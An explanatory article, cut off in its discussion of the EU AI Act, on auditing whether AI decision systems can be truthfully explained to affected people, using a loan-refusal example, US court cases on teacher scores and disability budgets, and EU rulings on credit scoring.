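# Explainability auditing: how to check whether an AI system can be understood and explained to the people concerned

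## What an explainability audit examines

An explainability audit systematically examines what an organisation tells people about its AI system. The auditor checks whether the organisation can explain the system's outputs, abilities and workings in terms a particular audience understands, and whether the explanation that audience receives is true. The audience may be a loan officer who works with the system, a customer whose application the bank refused, a regulator or a judge. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data rather than from a programmer, and many of these models are too large for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many methods for explaining such models. The main reason to audit these explanations is that they can be clear and confidently stated but wrong.

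### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

People in the field use terms such as "explainability" loosely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) acknowledges this in its technical specification on the subject, and defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Under this definition, a system can be explainable to one audience and not to another. A chart that satisfies a lender's data scientist, for example, may mean nothing to the person who applied for the loan.

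ISO's definition puts less weight on truth. ISO distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Either counts as an explanation if it is put in words people can follow. ISO also accepts that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is too lenient for an audit, because a lender could meet the definition by giving a good reason that its model never used. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which a model is explainable only if some explanation of it is accurate to the model, uses language the audience understands and serves its purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions from software engineering and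 also proposes making correctness part of the concept. On this stricter reading, explainability is the degree to which someone can truthfully convey a system's outputs, abilities and workings to a given audience.

Interpretability is often used as a synonym for explainability, as ISO acknowledges. In a narrower and more useful sense, a model is intrinsically interpretable if a person can follow its decision process by reading the model itself. Access to the model doesn't guarantee this, since a file of several million parameters may be public and still be unintelligible to everyone.

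A system is transparent when the people with a stake in it receive appropriate information about it, such as its data sources, measured performance, known limitations and design choices. A lender could publish all of this and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her, or it could give her a true and clear reason without disclosing the rest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds auditability, a system's capacity to be independently evaluated, which depends on things like documentation, logs and traceable data. An auditable system need not be explainable, and an audit may well establish that it isn't.

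### Audit, self-assessment and certification

In its guidelines for auditing management systems, ISO (2026) defines an audit as a systematic process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for testing and certification, extends the idea to products and services and adds that the requirements come before the audit. This order is especially important for explanations because fluent ones are persuasive. An auditor who reads the lender's letters before deciding what a good letter contains will tend to judge them good.

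A self-assessment is an organisation's check of its own system. It amounts to an internal audit, which ISO calls first-party, if it has criteria fixed in advance, recorded evidence and a finding; otherwise it is an opinion. ISO still counts an audit as first-party when a consultant does it under the organisation's control. Second-party audits are done by parties with an interest as users, such as a bank examining software it means to buy, and third-party audits by independent bodies. ISO's 2020 vocabulary lists regulators among the representatives of users, which would make their audits second-party, but its 2026 guidelines class regulatory audits as third-party. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

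Certification is a statement made after an examination. The glossary entry *Certification* from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, follows ISO in using the word only for attestation by a third party. A company that vouches for its own product makes a declaration. Electropedia's entry *first-party attestation* advises against calling this "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with independent certification.

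Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, warns that without a shared meaning of "audit", nobody can easily verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and that such claims may make harms worse. He also distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which assess a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which assess the provider's governance and quality management. An explainability audit is mainly technology-oriented, but it also has to find out who writes the refusal letters and from what information.

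### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender approves applicants who have savings of at least 10,000 euros, or who have both an income of at least 30,000 euros and no missed payment in the past year. One applicant's file shows savings of 9,500 euros, an income of 28,000 euros and one missed payment. The lender refuses her because her savings are too low and she meets neither of the other two conditions.

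The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. If it bought the system from a software company, that company is the provider. The applicant is the affected person.

Suppose the refusal letter gives the missed payment as the reason. The missed payment did help to rule out approval by the income route, but the lender would have refused her even with a clean record, because her income is also too low. If she believes the letter, waits until the missed payment is more than a year old and applies again with the same savings and income, the lender will refuse her again. The letter is therefore a bad explanation, even though it is easy to understand and an experienced loan officer would probably find it plausible.

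### Outputs, abilities and workings

An auditor can examine explanations of a system's outputs, abilities and workings. Outputs are individual results, such as a particular refusal. Abilities are what the system can and cannot do, how reliably, and under what conditions. Workings are the process that turns inputs into outputs. Explaining one of these well does not mean the others have been explained.

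Suppose a lender replaced its written rule for approving loans with a large neural network that made the same decisions. The lender could still truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have been approved with savings of 10,000 euros, and anyone could check this by running her file again with the higher figure. But it might be that nobody at the lender knows how the network reaches its decisions.

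Knowing how a system works doesn't establish what it can do. The written rule is short enough to print on the back of the letter, so its workings are as clear as they could be. But if the lender also tells customers that the system identifies people who can afford to repay, it is claiming an ability, and only repayment records could support that claim.

An organisation may be able to explain an AI system's abilities without being able to explain its individual outputs. For example, a hospital might know from careful trials how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, on which scanners and in which patients, and explain this well to its doctors. In one of ISO's scenarios, a doctor considers overruling such a tool because its diagnosis is atypical. She needs to know why the tool gave this patient this diagnosis, and she can't learn that from the error rates.

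### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a single output, and a global explanation describes how the model determines its outputs in general. For the lender, the global explanation is the rule itself, and the local explanation is that the applicant was 500 euros short on savings and failed two conditions of the other route to approval. A true explanation of one kind can mislead when someone uses it as the other. "Another 500 euros in savings would have been enough" is correct for her but useless to an applicant with no savings, an income of 29,500 euros and a clean record, who needs 500 euros more in income. A global statement that savings count for more than income across all customers would not explain either applicant's refusal.

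Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. These include short lists of rules, small decision trees, simple points tables and the lender's rule. The model itself is the explanation, though a careless letter-writer can still misreport it. For other models, someone applies a separate method to the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation, often a simplified account of what the model did. An auditor can test whether this explanation matches the model. ISO points out that people also use post-hoc methods on models they could simply read. The term "black box" can mean either that a model is unreadable or that an outsider is allowed to see only its outputs. The lender's rule is readable, but it would be a black box in the second sense if the lender let an auditor see only its decisions.

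Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The best-known methods are SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs, and LIME, which fits a simpler model to the original's behaviour around one case. The shares depend on which changes the method tries. If it changes one input at a time in the applicant's file, savings get all of the responsibility, because no other single change would have reversed the refusal. If it also tries changes in combination, income and the missed payment get smaller shares, because together they would have reversed it. Neither result is a mistake, but an applicant who sees a bar chart of the shares can't tell which kind of changes the method tried, or how much she would need to change to reverse the refusal. ISO also warns that the inputs to a model are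 not always what the person supplied. For example, the applicant may have handed over bank statements, from which other software counted the missed payments before the model ran.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change. The applicant has two short ones: she would have got the loan with savings of 10,000 euros, or with an income of 30,000 euros and no missed payment. Counterfactuals suit affected people because they suggest something to do, and because they can be true and complete without describing how the model works internally. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose among them. Both of hers are correct, but the first requires saving 500 euros, which she might do in a few months, while the second requires a raise and for the missed payment to drop out of the one-year window.

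### The 2021 proposal

*Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021), by a group from three German universities and a legal consultancy, gave the fullest early account of auditing explainability separately from fairness or accuracy. It argues that no single discipline can define the requirements. A computer scientist can determine whether an explanation matches the model but not whether a customer understands it. The paper proposes four perspectives, with sample questions for each.

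| Perspective | Questions for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Technical | Can people gain insight into the system, either from its design or through added methods? Does the information describe the decision process accurately? Can the explanations adapt to different people's needs? Is explainability more important here than accuracy or efficiency, and can the organisation justify its choice? |
| Psychological | Does the information help people understand the decision process? Does it fit their goals and situation? Can they find and use it easily? Is it free of deception? |
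| Legal | When does data protection law permit the processing? What does the law require on cybersecurity? What rules apply to the use of AI systems, including the EU's AI Act, at that time still a proposal? |
| Ethical | Does the information let a human decide responsibly, and let others work out who is answerable? Does it let people detect and assess discrimination? Does it respect a moral right to explanation, so that people can contest decisions? |

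Several of these questions go beyond truth and clarity. The example for the question about fit is a doctor who wants detail when asking why a system produced a diagnosis, but something quite different when choosing a treatment under time pressure. The question about deception reflects the fact that deployers and users can want different things. An auditor would have grounds to object if the lender's letter mentioned only the savings route, next to an advertisement for the lender's own savings account, even if every word of the letter were true.

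The legal row is the weakest because its questions mostly concern whether an organisation may process the data and keeps it secure. A system could meet those requirements without explaining anything to anyone. The AI Act has since become law, and the current legal requirements for explanations are a separate subject.

In a longer paper from an overlapping group, *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five groups whom explanations may be for: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They argue that explanations serve any of these people's aims only by improving understanding. They also reviewed more than 100 publications that present explainability as a means to trust, fairness, safety and other goals, and found that most asserted the benefit and only a minority offered empirical evidence. An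 auditor should therefore not assume that an explanation helps its readers unless somebody has checked.

### What has followed

Langer and colleagues describe the dimensions in their auditing proposal as rough and leave the concrete process, the certification scheme and a full checklist to later work. An auditor with only the table above would not know how much accuracy is enough or what evidence would answer any of the questions.

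Some of the missing parts now exist. The German standards institute DIN (2023) published a guide to explainability across an AI model's life cycle, though it is explicitly not a requirements specification. ISO's 2025 specification supplies definitions and a catalogue of methods, and lists auditors among the people who need them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) comes closer to an audit instrument. It provides four criteria for which an assessor can set acceptance thresholds, but demonstrates them only for heatmaps on medical images. For research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist and a tool in which a language model searches a written explanation for explicit evidence on each point. This can reveal missing checks but not whether the reported ones were sound.

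None of this adds up to an agreed method. Leue and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there was still no universally applicable definition of explainable systems or guide to developing them, and they present their own definitions as a step towards auditing and certification. For now an auditor has to assemble a procedure, and ordinary audit practice provides the frame. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) run from initiating and preparing an audit, through collecting information and generating findings, to the report and the follow-up. Adapted to explanations, the steps are:

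1. Decide which systems need the closest examination.
2. Identify the audiences and turn their questions into criteria.
3. Obtain access to the model, the records and the explanations that people actually received.
4. Test whether the explanations are true of the model.
5. Test whether people understand them and can use them.
6. Check what the organisation claims about the system's abilities.
7. Trace disputed decisions from the file to the letter.
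8. Report the findings with their evidence, and return to see whether the organisation has acted on them.

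## Deciding which systems need the closest examination

A thorough explainability audit is slow and needs people with several kinds of training, so an auditor who faces dozens of systems has to decide how deeply to examine each one. A light audit may mean reading what the deployer tells its users and trying the system on a few cases. In a deep one the auditor also inspects the model, tests explanations on the people who receive them and follows individual decisions from the file to the letter. Five criteria set the depth:

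- how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, and whether anyone could undo it
- how many people the system affects
- how likely they are to dispute its decisions
- whether a human can really overrule it
- whether its errors would come to light without an explanation

Two American lawsuits, one over teachers' jobs and one over disability benefits, show what can happen when a system does badly on most of these.

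### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the state average and sorted the teacher into one of five bands. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers and their union sued.

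According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its software as a trade secret and did not show it to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Teachers did receive a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the students linked to them, but none of these would have revealed a faulty calculation. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake that someone did find, because changing one score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter every other teacher's score.

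The court considered separately whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the scores measured good teaching. Precedent entitled a teacher facing dismissal to know the cause "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". The judge found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to show errors in their scores and allowed their claim to proceed. On the second question he sided with the district, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He added that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not base dismissals on them.

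This was a ruling on a motion, not a final judgment, and the parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It also promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to the union's press release, reposted in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017). The union's side expected this to end the practice altogether. In a statement, the American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

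### Disability budgets in Idaho

Houston's scores came from complicated software, but people in Idaho could not find out why their support had shrunk even though the calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for some adults with developmental disabilities to live at home rather than in an institution. Idaho set each person an annual budget. An assessor ticked boxes on a form about needs such as feeding and mobility, and a program calculated the budget from the answers. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes one woman's budget, which started at a standard $24,476.75, minus $3,190.68 for her age and plus $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

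The state attached this calculation to the notice it sent her. But no one can learn from a list of this year's amounts why the total is lower than last year's. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), that some budgets had fallen by as much as 42%. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), the judge objected that the notice listed several factors that might have affected a budget without identifying the ones that had.

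The state could not defend the budget amounts either. It had begun with the records of 3,512 participants, many of which were plainly wrong, and its statistical software could use only 733. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they had never counted. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them, and the state then abolished this review. The 62% figure overstates how often the tool was wrong if mainly people with inadequate budgets got the review, but it is still alarming.

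People could still appeal, but hearing officers had no authority to change a budget. Before the hearing, an official could raise a budget if "health and safety" required it, but no regulation defined that phrase, and when she refused, the state did not tell people why. The state also barred people from using the assessment booklet at the hearing because a publisher owned the copyright, although a few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

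In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. It ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly, write down the standard for appeals, and make sure every participant had someone competent to help. A settlement followed that year. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page from the plaintiffs' side, the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up progress.

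An auditor who checked only whether a person could follow the Idaho formula would have passed it without noticing the bad data behind the amounts or how many people received too little. A simple formula can also be kept secret. According to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho, the state called its methods secret, and the plaintiffs got access to the documents behind their budgets only through an injunction and a partial settlement.

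### The UK committee's findings on opacity and remedy

Both lawsuits predate the current generation of AI, but *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes much the same combination of problems today. After more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, the committee concluded that AI systems are opaque, that people often do not know when one affects them, and that gaps in regulation leave some people harmed by AI without redress. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee's accompanying statement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), connects opacity with redress, because a person who can't see how a system contributed to a decision has little basis for challenging it.

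The committee wants an AI Bill that imposes heavier duties on riskier systems and requires high-risk systems to be approved before use. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's examples of low-risk uses, which include shopping and planning social events. It also quotes the committee's proposal that deployers of systems with significant effects give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use AI for. This duty is weaker than it may sound. Houston's teachers knew what the district used EVAAS for, but that did not help them find errors in their scores.

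None of this is law. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (1 December 2026) complains that it had still not appeared.

### Applying the five criteria

The auditor judges severity by asking what the worst plausible mistake would do to someone and how much of the damage a later correction would repair. Back-payment of a benefit does not restore a home the claimant lost in the meantime. Some of the Idaho plaintiffs argued that the cuts put them at risk of having to move into an institution.

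The number of people affected matters because a single fault in a model recurs in every similar case, but it should not outweigh severity. A film service may have a hundred million users, while the Idaho programme had about 3,600 participants, so an auditor who multiplied harm by headcount or added up points could choose the wrong system to examine. Headcount is more useful for ranking systems whose mistakes are serious.

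Complaint records are a poor guide to how likely people are to dispute a decision. People don't complain about a system they have never heard of, and some who have heard of it can't manage to file a complaint. A service coordinator in Idaho testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. The auditor should estimate how many people would object if they knew about the decision and had help.

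Most deployers can point to a human who reviews the system's output, but the Joint Committee warns that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer needs the authority to change the result, information that did not come from the system, enough time, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Houston argued that a hearing officer could always disregard a teacher's score. The judge did not believe this, because the district had made low scores a ground for dismissal and had set targets for removing the teachers who got them. Courts have been more lenient where a score is one consideration among several. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consult a proprietary risk score in sentencing because it did not determine the sentence. An auditor can go further than a court by asking how often reviewers overrule the system.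 A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Adding some deliberately wrong outputs to the reviewers' queue would help to tell which.

Some errors become obvious to the people using the system, as when a navigation app sends a driver to a closed road. Others can be found only by examining the reasons for the system's output, so an explanation may be the only safeguard against them.

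US courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure a public body owes someone. Under the test that both the Texas and Idaho courts applied, they consider the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. An auditor of a private company is not bound by this test but can borrow its structure, starting with the severity of the worst possible mistake. If that mistake is trivial and easy to undo, a light audit is enough. If it is serious, the audit should be deep unless errors are easy to see and someone with authority can correct them quickly.

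| | Film recommender | Loan model | Benefits-fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible mistake | A wasted evening | A refusal that costs someone a home or a business | Loss of the money for food and rent |
| People affected | Millions | Thousands | Possibly every claimant |
| Disputes | Rare | Common, if refused applicants get a reason | Few, because claimants may not know about the flag |
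| Human control | The viewer picks another film | Depends on the loan officer's authority | Depends on whether investigators look beyond the flag |
| Would errors show? | Yes, within minutes | Wrongful approvals do, wrongful refusals don't | Rarely |
| Depth | Light | Deep, above all on the refusal letters | Deepest |

For viewers of the film recommender, the auditor only needs to check on a few test accounts whether the "because you watched" labels are true. But if the service promises film-makers equal treatment, the auditor should examine that promise more closely, because a film-maker whose income depends on the service can't see that the system has stopped recommending her film.

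The loan model deserves closer examination because the lender sees only one kind of error. It finds out when a customer it approved fails to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its own records can therefore make an overcautious model look accurate. In the invented example from the first section, the rule is three lines long, so testing the model would be quick. The auditor should spend their time on the letter, because the fault was there. It gave as the reason a missed payment that made no difference to the result.

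The fraud flag's errors do severe harm and are hard to see. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 2% of them commit fraud. A system that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants would flag 16,000 guilty people and 49,000 innocent ones. Three in four of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong, although the agency could truthfully say that its system clears 95% of honest claimants. If the agency suspends payments while it investigates, claimants are harmed before any person has judged their case.

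Such systems are already in use. Rijo reports that the Joint Committee lists benefits-fraud detection among the British public sector's uses of AI. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government records to pick out possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The Dutch state had declined to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check them.

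### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Much of this work would be unnecessary if deployers used models that people could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her term "black box" also covers a model that its owner keeps secret, so EVAAS would qualify. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

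1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people need to know what the model actually did with the case.
2. A post-hoc explanation can't reliably tell them. If it agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation can't tell which group it belongs to.
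3. An interpretable model doesn't have this gap, because the model is its own explanation.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, someone can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
5. Deployers should therefore use the interpretable model.

The claim about post-hoc explanations is too broad. It applies to explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one, but not to counterfactuals, which can be exactly true even of a model that nobody understands. But a true counterfactual covers only the change it mentions, so an applicant would not learn from it that the lender had entered her income wrongly, or that the model had used information it shouldn't have. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that someone who disputes a SHAP or LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, made by a different system, and so has not yet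 challenged the decision.

Most deployers would reject the claim about accuracy, but it is the claim with the most evidence. Rudin points to criminal justice, where a model made of a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and asked teams to build a black box from real credit histories and then explain it. Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead. In 2019, she and the historian Joanna Radin reported that the black-box and interpretable models they tried differed in accuracy by about 1%, which was within the margin of error. In medicine, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) tested a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that let doctors inspect every component on a graph. It predicted deaths about as well as the less readable alternatives.

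These results all come from tables with meaningful columns, such as income, age or number of missed payments. They are much weaker evidence about images, speech or free text, where large neural networks clearly outperform short lists of rules. They also come from researchers who specialise in building interpretable models, which Rudin acknowledges takes more effort than training a black box. Her argument is strong for a loan model that uses a table of financial data, and a deployer who rejects it should have results that justify doing so.

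Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks Rudin's remedy does not work for large language models, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes instead that a language model read the documents and a Bayesian network do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is an explicit diagram of which facts bear on which conclusions and how strongly. Leonelli sketches this approach for benefit eligibility and concedes that translating between the two parts is an unsolved problem. Dividing the work is useful to an auditor even without a full solution. For example, a bank that uses a language model to read payslips can still decide the loan with a readable rule, and the auditor can check separately whether the model read the payslips correctly.

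### Reliability instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of why it helps. Medicine also has a long history of plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. If an opaque system detects a disease better than one that people can understand, insisting on the understandable one will harm some patients. London would therefore ask for rigorous evidence that the system works for a defined purpose and group of patients.

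Caruana's pneumonia research shows how strong that evidence has to be. Models trained on hospital records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, which was true in the records because hospitals had treated these patients as emergencies. A system that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, yet it would have scored well on more records from the same hospitals. The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was readable. London could reply, probably rightly, that a proper trial would also have exposed it. But patients would have been harmed in that trial unless somebody stopped it early.

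His argument is also harder to apply outside medicine. A hospital can track how its patients fared, but a lender has no repayment record for the people it refused. And a person who disputes a decision is asking about her own case. Idaho's officials defended their budget tool by pointing out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The US District Court for the District of Idaho replied that "averages do not negate specifics". But the court's remedy for the tool itself was regular testing, and better notices would not have corrected the amounts. For loans and benefits, an auditor should therefore want both evidence that the system is reliable overall and an explanation that lets a person find the error in her own file.

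Another objection is that explanations may not serve the people they are meant for. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, warns that they are often incomplete and can widen the gap in power between those who build a system and the people its decisions affect. She draws on a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanation methods to help their own engineers find faults, and rarely to inform anyone outside. The sample is small and the study is six years old, but the incentive she describes remains, because the organisation that writes an explanation also chooses what to leave out. Newman concludes that explanations need to be combined with testing and independent auditing, and that for some high-stakes decisions it may be better not to use deep learning at all.

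### Questions for a deployer that chose an opaque model

An opaque model isn't a failing in itself, but the deployer should be able to defend the choice with records made at the time. The auditor can ask:

- **What was the best interpretable model you tried, and how much worse was it?** The comparison should use the same data and state the margin of error. If nobody tried one, the auditor should record that the deployer has no evidence that it needed an opaque model.
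- **Is the model opaque because it is complex, or because the provider keeps it secret?** Secrecy is a matter of contract, and the deployer could have negotiated different terms or bought something else.
- **Who benefits from the extra accuracy?** A slightly better prediction of default saves the lender money, while it is the applicant who goes without a clear reason.
- **Have you checked the outputs yourselves, and when did you last do so?** Houston never had, and Idaho had not kept up the annual recalculation that it knew its tool needed.
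- **How would you discover a wrongful refusal or a false accusation?** A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many repay. A benefits agency could investigate some claimants at random and compare the results with those for the people it flagged.
- **How often do staff overrule the system, and what happens to them when they do?**
- **Can you correct one person's result without rerunning everyone's?**
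- **What can the affected person check for herself?** What the law entitles her to is a separate matter, and it may be less than she needs to find a mistake.

Vague answers are a reason to examine the system more deeply than the five criteria alone would suggest. If the deployer can't say how it would notice a serious error, the auditor should report that without waiting for the tests of the explanations to finish.

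## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Auditors can choose many of the criteria for an audit, but deployers must meet the legal ones. In the European Union, these come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and, for loans, the Consumer Credit Directive. None of them includes a sample refusal letter. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and lawyers argued for years over whether this gave them a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court answered that question in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract.

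### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. The Court of Justice of the EU describes the dispute that followed in *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). After CK asked for the reasons, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency appealed, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had combined certain socio-demographic data about her with equal weight, which the Austrian court considered insufficient. The Austrian judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had added nothing since losing.

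CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal apparently showed that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

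The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help a person use her GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and put her side of the case, and she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful", which include useful, relevant, important and intelligible, and treated these senses as complementary. An explanation must therefore be both useful and intelligible.

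This is why the court did not simply adopt the expert's list. A complex formula on its own is not a concise and intelligible explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every computing step. But the company must still explain its model, however complex it is. The person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and how the company used them (Court of Justice of the EU, press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

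For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They said the Vienna court could accept this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, but they did not require it. Because a counterfactual covers only the change it mentions, a careful lender should also name the data in its letter, so that the applicant can challenge any of it. The ruling does not stop a lender from attaching the formula for anyone who wants it.

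The word "actually" means the law requires an explanation to be true, a requirement that ISO's definition of explainability doesn't include. The court applied this requirement to the mismatch between CK's two results. If the agency had withheld the profile it sent to the operator, CK could obtain that profile under her general right to see her data. If the two results differed, the agency also had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the result that was used.

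However, the court did not give CK a way to test the explanation herself. She can check whether her date of birth or address is right, but she has to trust the agency's account of how it used them unless an authority, a court or an auditor verifies that account. The Vienna judges had worried that a company could give false information this way without anyone noticing.

### Who decides on trade secrets

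Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a country can't exclude access in advance in this way. A company that considers part of an explanation secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the person gets all, some or none of the disputed material, but secrecy can't justify telling the person nothing at all.

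An auditor can therefore ask the deployer which parts of the explanation it has withheld as secret, which authority or court has seen them, and what that body decided. A deployer that has told customers its method is proprietary, but has submitted nothing to an authority or court, has made a decision that belongs to that body. This procedure doesn't by itself entitle a private auditor to see the secret, so the auditor needs another basis for access, such as a contract.

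For someone who wants to know about her own case, this is better than the Houston ruling. That ruling left SAS's software secret, whereas here an official can examine the secret on her behalf. The process is also slow. CK had a favourable judgment in 2019, and in 2025 the EU court sent the case back to Vienna because it interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute.

### When a score counts as a decision

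The right to this explanation depends on there being an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. Credit agencies used to argue that they made no decisions, because they only supplied scores and the bank decided.

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), rejected that argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The judges applied three conditions, all of which have to hold:

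1. There is a decision, which the court understood broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. Automated processing alone produces it. Nobody disputed that this was true of the score.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases.

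A score is therefore itself a decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

To check the third condition, the auditor should ask the lender how many applicants with scores below its usual cut-off it approved last year, and why. If it approved almost none, the agency has to explain the score, even if a loan officer signs every refusal. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the condition is met when a lender approves one low scorer in five. In that case the auditor should report the figure and leave the legal conclusion to a lawyer.

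The ruling also affects whether such decisions are lawful at all, because Article 22 prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by the person's explicit consent. A decision that meets none of these conditions is unlawful even if the letter explains it perfectly.

### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

The AI Act deals with explanation in three main places. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain an output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it automatically, and overrule or stop it.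 Neither article directly entitles a refused applicant to anything. But a lender whose supplier sent poor instructions will struggle to write refusal letters that explain its decisions accurately, so an auditor should read the instructions before the letters.

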